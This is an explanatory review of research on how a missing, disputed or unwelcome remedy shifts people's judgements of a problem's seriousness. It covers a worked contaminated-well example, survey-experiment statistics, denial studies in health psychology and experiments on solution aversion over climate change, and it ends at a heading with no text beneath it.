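# How the lack of an agreed remedy affects judgements of a problem's seriousness

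## What is being judged, and four ways a remedy can be lacking

People often judge how serious a problem is partly by whether anyone agrees on what to do about it. Some take the lack of a remedy as a sign that the problem is small or unreal, while others find a danger more alarming because nobody seems able to stop it. Health psychologists, political scientists and risk researchers have each studied parts of this, mostly under different names, in settings that include medical tests, climate change, mobile phones, the ozone layer and, more recently, warnings about artificial intelligence. Here, an agreed remedy means a measure that most people who know the problem accept as workable and worth its cost.

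Suppose a town draws its drinking water from a single well, and the council writes to residents that a solvent from a closed dry cleaner's may have reached the water. One group of engineers wants to fit a carbon filter at the wellhead. Another thinks the filter will clog within months and wants to drill a new well uphill. A resident who reads this can form three separate judgements, and can easily shift from one to another without noticing.

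### Seriousness, tractability and priority

Seriousness is how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Say there is a one-in-five chance that the solvent has reached the well, and that if it has, ten people will fall ill over the next decade. That makes two expected cases, a figure we can calculate without knowing anything about filters. Tractability is how much of the problem further effort would remove, so the engineers' disagreement is relevant to it. Priority is how much attention or money the problem should get now, given its seriousness, its tractability and what people are already doing about it.

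(Health psychologists cut seriousness in two. In the National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity*, a guide to measuring the concept, severity covers only the consequences of an illness. The chance of getting it goes under vulnerability, and the two together make up threat.)

A less serious problem can deserve higher priority. Suppose the council also expects one serious injury over the decade at a junction near the school, and that traffic lights would remove four fifths of that risk. The same money spent on the well would, on the most pessimistic engineering estimate, prevent a tenth of the two expected illnesses. The lights would prevent 0.8 injuries on average, and the work on the well would prevent 0.2 illnesses. If the two harms are equally bad, the lights should come first, although the well is twice as serious a problem.

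*Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems* (Lauderdale and Blumenau, 2023) puts the same idea into a formula, G = E × S, where G is the benefit of government action, S is how bad the problem is for society, and E is how far a unit of government effort would reduce it. S is the number of instances of the problem times their average badness. People who compare charitable causes use a similar scheme with an extra term for work already under way. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, ranks causes by scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because the first money spent on a problem tends to fund the best opportunities. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* expresses the three terms as good done per percentage of the problem solved, percentage solved per percentage increase in resources, and percentage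 increase in resources per extra dollar. Their product is the good done per extra dollar.

Both schemes can give a problem lower priority because nothing can be done about it, without rating it as less serious. If no engineer can do anything about the well, E and G are both close to zero, but S is still two expected cases. A council can therefore spend its money elsewhere without misjudging the danger from the water. It should be careful, though, about inferring from "we can do little about this problem" that "this problem is probably minor".

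Survey questions often hide that step. Suppose the council asks, "How big a problem is the well?", with answers from 0 to 10. One resident answers 9 because she believes the solvent is in the well and is poisonous. Her neighbour thinks it probably never reached the well, but answers 9 because nobody seems to know how to deal with it. A third is as worried about the solvent as the first, but answers 3 because he expects a filter by autumn. A fourth answers 3 because he would rather the money went to the junction. The average answer wouldn't show what the town believes about its water.

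George Gallup's well-known American polling question from the 1930s, "What is the most important problem facing the country today?", has the same trouble. Wlezien (2003) argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that the answers combine how much people care about an issue with how much of a problem it is, meaning how far what they get falls short of what they want. He treats an "important problem" as the product of the two, so respondents name the issue with the largest product. Someone who cares a great deal about clean water but already has it will name another issue.

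Expected remedies also affect people's answers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, suspected that some people think a problem would be extremely serious if left alone, but leave it off their list because they expect society to deal with it. They wrote a version of Gallup's question that ends "if nothing is done to stop it". Health questionnaires seldom include such a clause. The National Cancer Institute points out that someone who goes for regular bowel-cancer screening may reasonably rate that cancer as less severe, because screening catches it earlier, at a more treatable stage. Penn Medicine's *Glossary* instead includes the consequences of leaving a condition untreated in its definition of severity. A 1984 scale for the perceived seriousness of breast cancer includes the item "Breast cancer is a hopeless disease", which is at least partly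 a belief about treatment.

The solution is to tell people what to assume about action, then ask about each judgement separately. Lauderdale and Blumenau asked some respondents which of two problems was worse for their country, and others which the government should try harder to fix. They measured tractability on a separate scale, from "completely impossible" to "extremely easy".

### Unknown, disputed, unwelcome and unadopted remedies

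"There is no agreed remedy" can describe four different situations in the town. The remedy is unknown if no engineer can say how to get the solvent out. It is disputed if, as in the story so far, the engineers know of several measures but disagree about which to use. It is unwelcome if they agree on one that the people judging the problem dislike, such as closing the well and buying water from the city at three times the price. It is unadopted if everyone accepts the filter but the council hasn't bought it. These situations can overlap. For example, a council may well leave the city connection unbuilt because residents hate it. But the resident learns something different from each situation.

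An unknown remedy suggests that the problem will be hard to solve, and leaves a resident facing solvent contamination with little hope. She has more reason for hope if the remedy is disputed. Engineers who argue over filters have usually accepted that there is something to filter, though a resident who notices only the disagreement may conclude that they doubt there is a solvent problem. If the remedy is unwelcome, she can act, but having to pay for it gives her a reason to want the problem not to be real. The failure to adopt a remedy is mostly evidence about the council.

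So a finding about one of these may not hold for another. An experiment in which people read that a disease has no treatment cannot show how they would react to doctors disagreeing about two treatments, or to a government that has not acted on an agreed plan.

### Four routes from a missing remedy to a judgement

Defensive denial means judging a threat smaller because believing in it is distressing and nothing seems to help. The idea draws on the extended parallel process model, Kim Witte's theory of how people respond to frightening health messages. As the National Cancer Institute describes the theory, people weigh threat against efficacy, the belief that a measure works and that one can carry it out. If efficacy is greater, they follow the advice and control the danger. If threat is greater, they control their fear instead, for example by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. For the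 town, this predicts that judged seriousness will drop most among frightened residents with no protection of their own, such as parents of small children who can't afford bottled water. Households with their own supply have no fear to manage, so they shouldn't show the drop. Handing out tap filters should bring the judgements back up.

Fatalism is easy to confuse with denial. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Benefits* (2020) describes fatalism as the belief that no action can change a bad outcome. A fatalist may think cancer is as serious as her doctor does and still skip screening because she sees no benefit in it. A researcher who measures only what people do, or intend to do, can't tell her from someone in denial.

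Solution aversion is doubting a problem because one dislikes the solution that comes with it. Once the council proposes to close the well, residents on tight budgets would probably begin to question the laboratory's readings because of the price of city water, whether or not the solvent frightens them, while residents who always wanted city water would find the same readings convincing. The doubt depends on the particular solution proposed, so experimenters who test for solution aversion, for instance with climate policy, change the solution and keep the problem the same.

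The inference from inaction is the reasoning that if a problem were serious, those responsible would already have agreed on a remedy and acted. It requires no strong feeling. "They've known since March," the resident thinks, "and they'd have shut the well if it were dangerous." She should lower her estimate of the danger a good deal if she trusts the council, but hardly at all if she has watched it take six years to mend a bridge. The reasoning fails where inaction has some other cause. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which plays a part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes work on its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think it very hard to solve. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how much more probable inaction is when a problem is minor than when it is grave.

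The sense that a danger is out of control makes it seem more serious. The psychologist Paul Slovic's list of features associated with dread, reproduced in Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, includes "uncontrollable" and "not easily reduced" as well as "catastrophic" and "involuntary". Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* adds uncertainty, meaning not having enough answers, and uses it to explain the widespread fear of new technologies. On this view, the engineers' quarrel should make residents rate the water as more dangerous than they would if the readings were the same but a filter was on order. The effect should be strongest among people who have no choice but to drink the water. Defensive denial predicts lower ratings from much the same people, so the two theories' predictions differ most for this group.

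Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of seriousness. The early health belief model, a theory of why people take up screening and vaccination, included the emotion a disease arouses in its perceived seriousness. Most later researchers leave the emotion out. A resident can become more frightened of the well without changing her estimate of how many people will fall ill.

Pairing each of the four routes with each of the four situations gives rough predictions of how residents will judge the well. These predictions follow from the definitions alone and could all turn out wrong.

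| Route | Unknown remedy | Disputed remedy | Unwelcome remedy | Unadopted remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive denial | Lower, if residents are frightened | Lower, if they conclude that nothing works | Little change, unless they can't afford it | Lower, if they can't protect themselves |
| Solution aversion | No change | Lower, if they dislike every option | Lower, among those who would pay | No change, if they like the filter |
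| Inference from inaction | Slightly lower | Lower | Little change, as the cost explains the delay | Lower, among those who trust the council |
| Danger out of control | Higher | Higher | Little change | Higher, if nobody seems to be in charge |

### How a survey experiment works

Asking residents how worried they are and whether they have heard of a remedy would not tell the council much about how knowing of a remedy affects worry. People who know about the filter have probably read the most about the solvent, and that reading may be what worries them. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what each resident is told.

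In an example with invented numbers throughout, the council picks 600 residents and sends each one of three letters, chosen at random. All three letters contain the same readings. One also reports that the engineers agree on a filter, another reports that they disagree about the fix, and the third gives only the readings. Random assignment should give each group of 200 about the same number of worriers, parents and people who distrust the council, so that any difference in the groups' average answers comes from either the letters or luck. The residents who receive only the readings are the control group. Without them, the council couldn't tell whether a gap between the other two groups arose because the disagreement lowered people's judgements or because the agreement raised them.

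If the average rating of seriousness, from 0 to 10, is 6.5 in the control group and 6.0 among those who read about the quarrel, the effect is half a point. To compare it with effects on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the standardised effect size is 0.25. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.25 means a randomly chosen member of the control group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measures are percentage points and odds ratios. If the share who call the water a serious danger falls from 60% to 50%, the drop is ten percentage points, and the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.0, an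 odds ratio of 0.67.

Any such figure is uncertain because of chance. With 200 people in each group, the half-point effect has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points. With 50 in each group, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.3, and the council couldn't say whether the quarrel had lowered or raised judgements. Journals are also more likely to publish striking results, which occur by chance more often in small samples than in large ones. This is why researchers value replication, which means running the study again with new people to see whether the effect returns at a similar size. Using the same letters in another town would test whether the first result was due to chance. Using letters about a different hazard would show whether the effect applies to missing remedies in general or only to solvents in wells.

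The average change can be near zero because opposite changes cancel out, as when the quarrel frightens half the town and lets the other half stop worrying. To tell the routes apart, an experimenter has to look at whose judgements changed (the frightened, the people who would pay, or the people who trust the council), and comparing these subgroups requires far larger samples than comparing whole groups.

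A badly written letter can also bias the results, even with random assignment. Residents who read that no filter will remove this solvent may infer that it is unusually harmful, which is itself a reason to rate the problem as more serious. If their ratings then go up, part of the rise comes from that inference and not from the missing remedy. Experimenters can reduce this bias by describing the harm in the same detail in every version, so that readers have less to guess.

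## Medical tests for a condition with and without a treatment

In *Appraising the Threat of Illness* (1988), Peter Ditto, John Jemmott and John Darley invented both an illness and a treatment to study how a missing remedy affects people's judgement of a threat. They tested 72 students for a risk factor that doesn't exist, then gave some a positive result and others a negative one. They told half the students about a simple preventive treatment and told the rest nothing about treatment. The students then rated how serious the risk factor was, how life-threatening the disease was, and how accurate the test was.

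*The Impact and Desirability of News of Risk for Schizophrenia* (Alder, Young and colleagues, 2013) describes a later version of the bogus test. A volunteer rinses with a mouthwash, and the experimenter adds a chemical to the saliva and tells the volunteer that they have an enzyme deficiency. At the end, the experimenter reveals that neither the deficiency nor the test is real.

Ditto and colleagues found that students who tested positive rated the risk factor as less serious, the disease as less life-threatening and the test as less accurate. This was especially true of those who hadn't heard about the treatment. We would expect this pattern from defensive denial, because these students had something to fear and knew of no way to deal with it.

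Two other explanations fit less well. A student who tests positive but feels healthy might reasonably conclude that the deficiency can't be very harmful. That would explain why a positive result lowers the ratings, but not why it lowers them more when nobody mentions a treatment. Hearing about a treatment might suggest that doctors take the deficiency seriously, but students who tested negative heard about it too, so their ratings should have risen too.

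The experiment gives much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. The 72 students were divided equally into four groups of 18. The extra lowering caused by the missing treatment is a difference between two differences, and with so few students its 95% interval extends about 0.9 standard deviations either way. Also, the students who weren't told of a treatment weren't told that none existed, so some may have assumed there was one.

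Other researchers have since used a bogus deficiency to study different questions. In *Coping With Health Threat*, Croyle and Hunt (1991) gave every student a positive result in front of an actor posing as another participant. When the actor played down the deficiency, students became significantly less concerned about their own result. Croyle (1992) argued in *Appraisal of health threats* that the leading theories of coping with illness had neglected this influence of other people's reactions.

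Alder and colleagues used the bogus test on 144 psychology students, and told those outside the control group that the deficiency raised their risk of schizophrenia, cancer or depression. Students later said the news had affected them badly, but neither their answers at the time nor the levels of a stress hormone in their saliva showed any effect. Denial may have quickly reduced their fear, or the news may never have frightened them much.

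None of these later experiments compares seriousness ratings with and without a treatment. A study from outside medicine, *Feeling Deficient but Reluctant to Improve* (2021), is closer to the original design. It combined good or bad news about people's intelligence with high or low perceived control over it. Bad news raised the average score for defensive reactions from 3.81 to 5.17 when control seemed low, but only from 3.38 to 4.02 when it seemed high. This supports the idea that people defend themselves more against threats they can't control, although the study measured defensiveness, not how serious people think an illness is.

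### Avoiding a result and judging it minor

Other experimenters have asked whether people want to know their result at all. Erica Dawson, Kenneth Savitsky and David Dunning (2006) told participants that they were at risk of alopecia areata, a condition that can cause hair loss but doesn't otherwise threaten health. They told some participants that it was severe and untreatable, and others that it was treatable. According to HealthDay's *People Shun Help for Illnesses They View as 'Untreatable'* (2006), those who thought it untreatable were less likely to request a conclusive genetic test or volunteer for a future study. They also avoided an information brochure when they were alone with it.

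This could be a sensible decision, since a test is less useful if you can't act on the result. Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd (2012) found a way to separate that reasoning from defensiveness. *Self-affirmation May Break Down Resistance to Medical Screening*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes their three experiments, each with about 100 students. Each student chose a trait they valued, such as honesty, and wrote about how either they or a friend had shown it. Writing about oneself is a form of self-affirmation, which psychologists use to make people less defensive. The students then watched a video about a fictitious enzyme deficiency, completed an online risk calculator and decided whether to see their result.

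In the third experiment, some students were told that a pill could manage the deficiency, and others that no effective treatment existed. Among students who had written about a friend, those who were told there was no treatment avoided their result almost twice as often. Students who had written about themselves seldom avoided it in either case. Writing about one's own honesty doesn't make a medical result more useful, so the students who avoided their result can't all have been judging how useful it would be.

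An unpleasant next step can apparently deter people from learning a test result in much the same way as having no treatment. In the second experiment, Howell and Shepperd varied how unpleasant the follow-up examination would be after a high-risk result. Students who had not affirmed themselves avoided their result more often when they expected the examination to be unpleasant.

People who decline a test may still think the illness is serious. A fatalist can skip screening without thinking cancer any less serious, and someone else may refuse a test because she thinks the disease is terrible. In an NPR (2014) story about students who declined herpes tests, the economist Joshua Tasoff attributes such avoidance to anxiety. American Medical News (2013) reports that as many as 55% of people tested for HIV never return for their results, and most of them probably don't think HIV is harmless. It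 also describes a study of nearly 500 students and internet users in which thinking about the implications of a result beforehand made people about 50% more willing to learn their risk.

People's stated wishes are also a poor guide to what they will do. In another part of their study, Alder and colleagues asked students whether they would want to know if they were at risk of schizophrenia. About 81% said yes, but only 11% accepted an offer of free screening. Some may have been afraid, but others may just not have wanted another appointment.

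People who avoid a medical test may also underestimate their risk. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (NBER, 2012), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey report that untested people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease with no cure, put their chance of having it far below the objective figure. This is evidence of denial outside the laboratory. But researchers can't randomly assign a cure, so the study can't show how much of the optimism was due to the lack of one.

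### The extended parallel process model

The idea of defensive denial draws on Witte's model (1992), in which people first judge the threat and consider efficacy only if the threat seems large. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies the model to drivers who use their phones.

A driver watches a film about a crash caused by texting. If the threat seems small, she carries on as before. If it seems large, she considers whether putting the phone away would prevent a crash (response efficacy) and whether she could bring herself to do it (self-efficacy). If she is confident about both, she puts the phone away. If she isn't, she turns to fear control, for example by telling herself that she can text safely.

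*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists avoidance, rejection of the message and minimisation as forms of fear control. Only minimisation directly lowers judged seriousness. For example, a driver who switches off a film about texting at the wheel may still believe that texting while driving kills people.

The model implies that a more frightening message should backfire when efficacy is low, leaving people less inclined to protect themselves than a milder message would. The meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) found no conditions under which frightening messages backfired. Across 248 samples from 127 papers, these messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they included a statement about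 efficacy, but they also worked without one.

A stricter meta-analysis included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Raising the threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high and had no significant effect when it was low. Raising efficacy changed behaviour by 0.71 standard deviations, but only when the threat was high. Threat and efficacy therefore seem to work together, as Witte proposed, but even in these experiments a frightening message without an effective remedy had no measurable effect, rather than a harmful one.

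Individual experiments are less consistent. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) compared three versions of a course on preventing chronic disease. Adding coping advice to the threat did not significantly increase people's intentions to change their behaviour, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The meta-analyses found no backfire effect, which counts against a strong version of Witte's theory, in which frightened people who see no remedy routinely become more careless. This is weaker evidence about denial, because the meta-analyses mostly cover what people do, intend or think of the advice, and someone can play down a threat a little without changing any of those. The experiments also compared more and less frightening messages, not frightened and unfrightened people, as one of the researchers points out in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective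 at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). A message that frightens only a tenth of its audience could cause denial in that tenth and still have a positive average effect.

### News that a cancer is easy or hard to treat

Wu, Dijkstra and Dalley (2022), in *Two experimental studies on the differential effects of low and high treatability*, looked for denial among people reading about real diseases. In their first experiment, 717 Chinese and Dutch adults read an invented news article saying that doctors would be able to cure either 90% or 30% of bowel cancer patients within 20 years. A control group read about something unrelated to health. Half the participants also completed a self-affirmation exercise. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how firmly they planned to eat less red and processed meat and enough fruit and vegetables.

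The researchers expected denial mainly among people who doubted that diet could prevent bowel cancer. For someone one standard deviation below the average on this belief who read the 30% article, they estimated a score of 4.91 without self-affirmation and 5.47 with it. Self-affirmation made no significant difference for those who read the 90% article. Wu and colleagues concluded that the gloomy 30% article had made readers defensive, and that self-affirmation had removed the defensiveness.

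But doubters who read the unrelated article without self-affirmation scored 5.02. This isn't significantly higher than 4.91, so the gloomy article did not measurably reduce anyone's intentions. The article also had little effect on how treatable people thought bowel cancer was. Their ratings didn't differ significantly across the three groups, and the gap between the 30% and 90% groups was significant only on a one-sided test.

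A second experiment, with 342 Dutch adults, was about skin cancer. The articles predicted that doctors would cure 30% or 90% of patients within ten years, up from 20% at present. This time, Wu and colleagues also measured "message acceptance", meaning whether people agreed that sunshine raises the risk of skin cancer and how important they thought it was to protect oneself. These questions are closer to a judgement of the danger. The averages below are for people who doubted that sun protection works.

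| Article | No self-affirmation | Self-affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to health | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| 30% curable | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| 90% curable | 6.14 | 5.30 |

Self-affirmation again made readers of the 30% article more receptive, as the theory predicts. It also made readers of the 90% article much less receptive, which nobody had predicted. Wu and colleagues suggest that hopeful news may activate defences too, but these results give limited support to a theory that can explain a change in either direction. As before, neither article significantly lowered doubters' acceptance below that of the control group. Even the 30% article promised progress, and its readers rated skin cancer's treatability at 5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.50 among readers of the 90% article.

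The researchers did not ask participants in either experiment how serious the cancer was, and they measured people's doubts about prevention rather than assigning them at random. People who doubt that sunscreen works may differ from others in many ways. The experiments offer some evidence that people are defensive when a disease is hard to treat, but none that being told this makes them take the disease less seriously than being told nothing.

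### Denial as a substitute for prevention

Denial can also be treated as a choice with advantages and disadvantages. Schwardmann (2017), in *Motivated Health Risk Denial and Preventative Health Care Investments*, models a person who can cope with anxiety about an illness either by taking precautions or by believing she is unlikely to catch it. The two are substitutes in the economic sense, because she has little to fear and no need of denial if she is well protected, and she sees little point in protection if she is in denial.

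In the model, a person first observes her true risk of an illness, θ, and settles on a belief about it, b. She then learns how much effort a precaution would take, which is a random amount between zero and c̄. The precaution also has a price, p, and works with probability α. The illness would cause her a loss of L. She takes the precaution if the benefit she expects given her belief, αbL, is at least as large as the effort plus the price. Finally, she either falls ill or stays healthy.

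A low b spares her some dread while she waits, but leads her to skip precautions that would have been worth taking. If s is the weight she gives to her feelings about the future, the belief that best balances the two is

b = θ/(1 − s) − s(c̄ + αp) / ((1 − s)α²L),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. When s is zero, b equals θ and she is a realist.

Suppose that her true risk is 40%, the illness would do her 100 units of harm, and s is 0.2. The precaution is free but takes effort, which counts as anything up to 40 units. If the precaution is 90% effective, she will believe that her risk is 38%. If it is only 60% effective, she will believe that her risk is 22%. If it is less than about 45% effective, she will convince herself that she is in no danger. An ineffective precaution is seldom worth taking, so a false belief does her little harm and saves her a good deal of worry.

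Schwardmann and Witte both predict more denial when people can do less about a threat, but they differ on the effect of a larger threat. In Witte's model, a greater threat leads to more fear control if efficacy is low. In Schwardmann's, a larger loss or a higher true risk makes people more realistic, because mistakes become more harmful. In support, he cites the Huntington's research, in which people at higher objective risk were less prone to denial.

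The model also helps explain why preventive treatments and cures can have different effects. Ditto and colleagues told students about a preventive treatment, which corresponds to a higher α and should reduce denial. A cure reduces L, the harm from falling ill, so it should make people less careful. Wu and colleagues found something like this in a 2018 experiment, where news of better skin cancer treatment in the future lowered people's intentions to protect themselves. Advertisements for a remedy can similarly lower perceived risk. Wu and colleagues did not find the same drop in intentions in 2022.

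Under slightly different assumptions, Schwardmann also predicts when scare tactics will backfire. If people feel the effort of a precaution immediately and it doesn't add to their dread, making an illness more salient increases prevention only if 2α²θL is greater than c̄ + αp. With the numbers above, the precaution would have to be more than about 71% effective. Warning labels might therefore work on a moderate smoker but increase denial in an addict, for whom quitting is much harder.

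Most of the evidence for the model is indirect. Schwardmann points out that charging even a small price, rather than nothing, reduced take-up of bed nets by 75% and of deworming medicine by 80%. He argues that a higher price both discourages people directly and makes denial more attractive. But these figures measure purchases, not beliefs, and he acknowledges that a more direct test would examine whether people's beliefs about a risk vary with their ability to act. Ditto and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, but the students rated the condition's severity and the medical test's accuracy, whereas people in the model can misjudge only their chance of illness.

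### Dangers to oneself and to others

The participants in these experiments judged threats to their own health. A parent whose children drink from a contaminated well has at least as much reason to be afraid. Someone judging a danger to strangers, or to people who will live a century from now, may feel less fear and so have less need to deny the danger.

Participants in these studies heard that no treatment worked, or that few patients would recover, or they heard nothing about treatment. None heard doctors disagree about which treatment to use, so the results may not hold when the remedy is disputed.

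## Climate change presented with a welcome, unwelcome or missing solution

Climate change has several well-known remedies, and many people dislike at least one of them. Carbon taxes, for example, make fuel more expensive, and emissions limits give governments more power over business. Researchers can therefore present the same climate forecast with a solution that readers like, one they dislike, or none, and see whether this changes how many believe it.

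### A carbon tax or green technology

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) asked why American Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. Some psychologists had proposed that Republicans react differently to the danger itself. Campbell and Kay suspected that many Republicans mainly object to government regulation, the solution they hear about most. They ran one survey and three experiments. Each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*.

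In the survey, Republicans expected more economic harm from climate policies than Democrats did, and scored about one standard deviation higher on support for free markets. People who expected more harm were also more sceptical about climate change. This fits solution aversion, but the scepticism could instead cause the expectation of harm, because someone who already thinks the climate is fine will see a carbon tax as a cost with no benefit.

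The first experiment assigned participants different solutions to climate change. Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others read about a free-market approach, such as innovative green technology. Only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

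The question was about the size of the warming, which is one part of how serious climate change is. Nobody had to say how much money or attention climate change should get, so believing the tax would be useless gave a Republican no reason to give a lower answer.

Campbell and Kay again found signs of solution aversion in an experiment about air pollution that harms the lungs, rather than climate change. In their last experiment, they looked for it among more liberal people. Participants read about violent home break-ins and a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. When the proposal was for looser laws, those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. This suggests that judging problems by their solutions is not limited to conservatives or to people who distrust climate science.

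All three experiments tested an unwelcome remedy, so they can't show how Republicans would have judged the forecast if told that no solution existed or that economists disagreed about which solution to use.

Comparing two solutions also leaves it unclear whether the tax made Republicans more sceptical or the green technology made them less so.

The 33-point gap is also imprecise. If half the participants were Republicans and Campbell and Kay divided them equally, each figure comes from between 30 and 47 people. The 95% interval for the gap is about 14 to 52 points with 47 people in each group, and about 10 to 56 with 30. The effect is unlikely to be zero, but it could be a third of the size reported.

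### Why a disliked solution might lower belief

Campbell told Duke Today that, logically, a proposed solution shouldn't affect whether people believe in the problem. That is true if they learn nothing else from it. But a reader who sees a temperature forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax may suspect that whoever made the forecast wants the tax. If she thinks campaigners for carbon taxes exaggerate, it makes sense for her to trust the forecast less, even if she has no feelings about the tax itself.

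The same disagreement appears in wider research on climate opinion. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, contrast people who reason towards a conclusion they want with people who are trying to be accurate but distrust the evidence. Conservatives in either group might reject a climate message. An experimenter could tell the two groups apart by taking the forecast from one source and the policy from another, unconnected source. If solution aversion is the cause, the policy would still affect how people judge the forecast, whereas people who were only judging the forecaster's honesty should stop responding to the policy.

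Some participants may also have answered in protest. A Republican who privately expects three degrees of warming might answer "less" because agreeing would feel like voting for the tax. An experimenter could reduce protest answers by paying people for accuracy on questions about what scientists have measured.

Not all Republicans dislike regulation. Rode and colleagues cite a poll taken after the 2016 election in which 62% of Trump voters supported regulating the pollutants that cause global warming, and 77% supported generating renewable energy on public land. Policies described as taxes are especially unpopular, so a text about a carbon tax may have put off many Republicans who would have accepted other kinds of government action.

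### Neutral issues with a partisan solution

Climate change was already a partisan subject in 2014, so participants had heard years of political argument about it before the experiment. In *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), the original researchers and a new colleague chose issues on which liberals and conservatives did not already differ, and paired each with a liberal or a conservative solution. Across four experiments, the two groups came to disagree about how much the issue mattered.

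Kafka and colleagues attribute this partly to solution aversion and partly to its opposite, solution attraction, in which people exaggerate a problem because they like the solution. For example, a socialist might find a housing shortage more alarming after reading that rent control would end it. If solution attraction is common, a welcome remedy can make people judge a problem more serious than they would if no remedy were offered.

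The third experiment also supported a role for zero-sum thinking, the belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense. This suggests a different motive from the one in the 2014 paper. Someone who does not object to a policy might still resist acknowledging the problem because solving it that way would be a victory for the other party.

These experiments are the best evidence that a solution can create a political divide where none existed. They are weaker evidence about seriousness because they measured issue salience, which Kafka and colleagues define as how important or concerning people find an issue and how much attention or priority it deserves. A conservative who thinks a proposed regulation won't work could reasonably give the problem lower priority without rating it as any less bad. The 2014 question about degrees of warming didn't have this ambiguity. Combining the two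 designs by asking how many people a neutral issue harms would be more informative than either.

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere or by removing carbon dioxide from the air. It might appeal to people who dislike emissions limits, because it relies on new technology and seems to put less blame on industry.

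Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, tested this with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. They started from the cultural cognition thesis, which holds that people judge a risk partly by what it seems to imply about their group's values. On this view, a message carries both scientific content and a cultural meaning, so a supporter of free enterprise may hear a warning about carbon dioxide as an attack on commerce and stop listening to the science.

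The experiment kept the scientific information the same and changed its cultural meaning. People who learned that geoengineering could supplement limits on carbon dioxide were less divided along cultural lines over whether climate science was valid. Solution aversion would also predict this, so the result can't show which of the two theories is right.

A rival prediction was that people would worry less about climate change after hearing of a technical fix. The experiment found no sign of this. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, reported that people who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group.

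The divide can narrow because doubters come to trust the science more or because believers come to trust it less, so a narrower divide isn't always an improvement. Average concern rose slightly, which makes it unlikely that believers simply lost interest, although concern is different from trust in a piece of research.

Andy Skuce argued on the climate website Skeptical Science that the fictional article given to the experiment's participants misrepresented mainstream views of geoengineering (*Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, Skuce, 2015). If he is right, the experiment shows the effect of an attractive account of geoengineering, and an accurate one might do less to win over sceptics. This objection matters more for planning a public information campaign than for deciding whether solutions affect belief, since a misleading description of a solution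 can still change what people think of the problem.

### Frightening messages and belief in a just world

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer came closer to testing the effect of a missing remedy in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Their explanation relies on just-world belief, the idea that people generally get what they deserve.

The idea comes from an experiment by Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons (1966), in which female students watched another woman apparently receive painful electric shocks. Some observers voted to stop the shocks and learned that she would be paid instead. They thought better of her than observers who expected the shocks to continue. Lerner and Simmons concluded that when people can't correct an injustice, some protect their belief in a just world by deciding that the victim is at fault.

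Climate change will harm many young children, who would be hard to blame for it. Feinberg and Willer proposed that people who strongly believe the world is just would protect that belief by doubting global warming rather than by blaming the children. A solution should make this doubt unnecessary, because the children could then be saved.

In their first experiment, 97 students at Berkeley read one of two versions of a news article about global warming. Both began with the same scientific facts, but one ended with catastrophic consequences and the other with possible solutions, such as technologies to cut emissions. Strong believers in a just world became more sceptical about climate change after the catastrophic ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. Weak believers did not show this pattern.

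One article ended with more catastrophe and the other with more solutions. Some readers may have rejected the first because it seemed exaggerated, whether or not it offered a solution. Isolating the effect of a missing remedy would require two articles that describe the same catastrophe, with a solution added to only one.

The second experiment was designed to vary people's belief in a just world, not the solution. As Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes it, 45 people in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Half of them had sentences meant to strengthen that belief, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others had sentences meant to weaken it, such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone also watched an alarming video about climate change with children in danger, and the first group ended up more sceptical.

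This tests the role of just-world belief better than simply measuring the belief does. But with 45 people split between two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1, any significant result would overstate it at least sixfold.

Willer and Feinberg later acknowledged that their original studies were underpowered and that public opinion about climate change had shifted since. With two colleagues, they proposed several large replications, with 6,860 participants in total, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). Some would repeat the original procedure and others would test the same idea in a different way. The paper is a plan and contains no results.

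### Ten climate messages in one experiment

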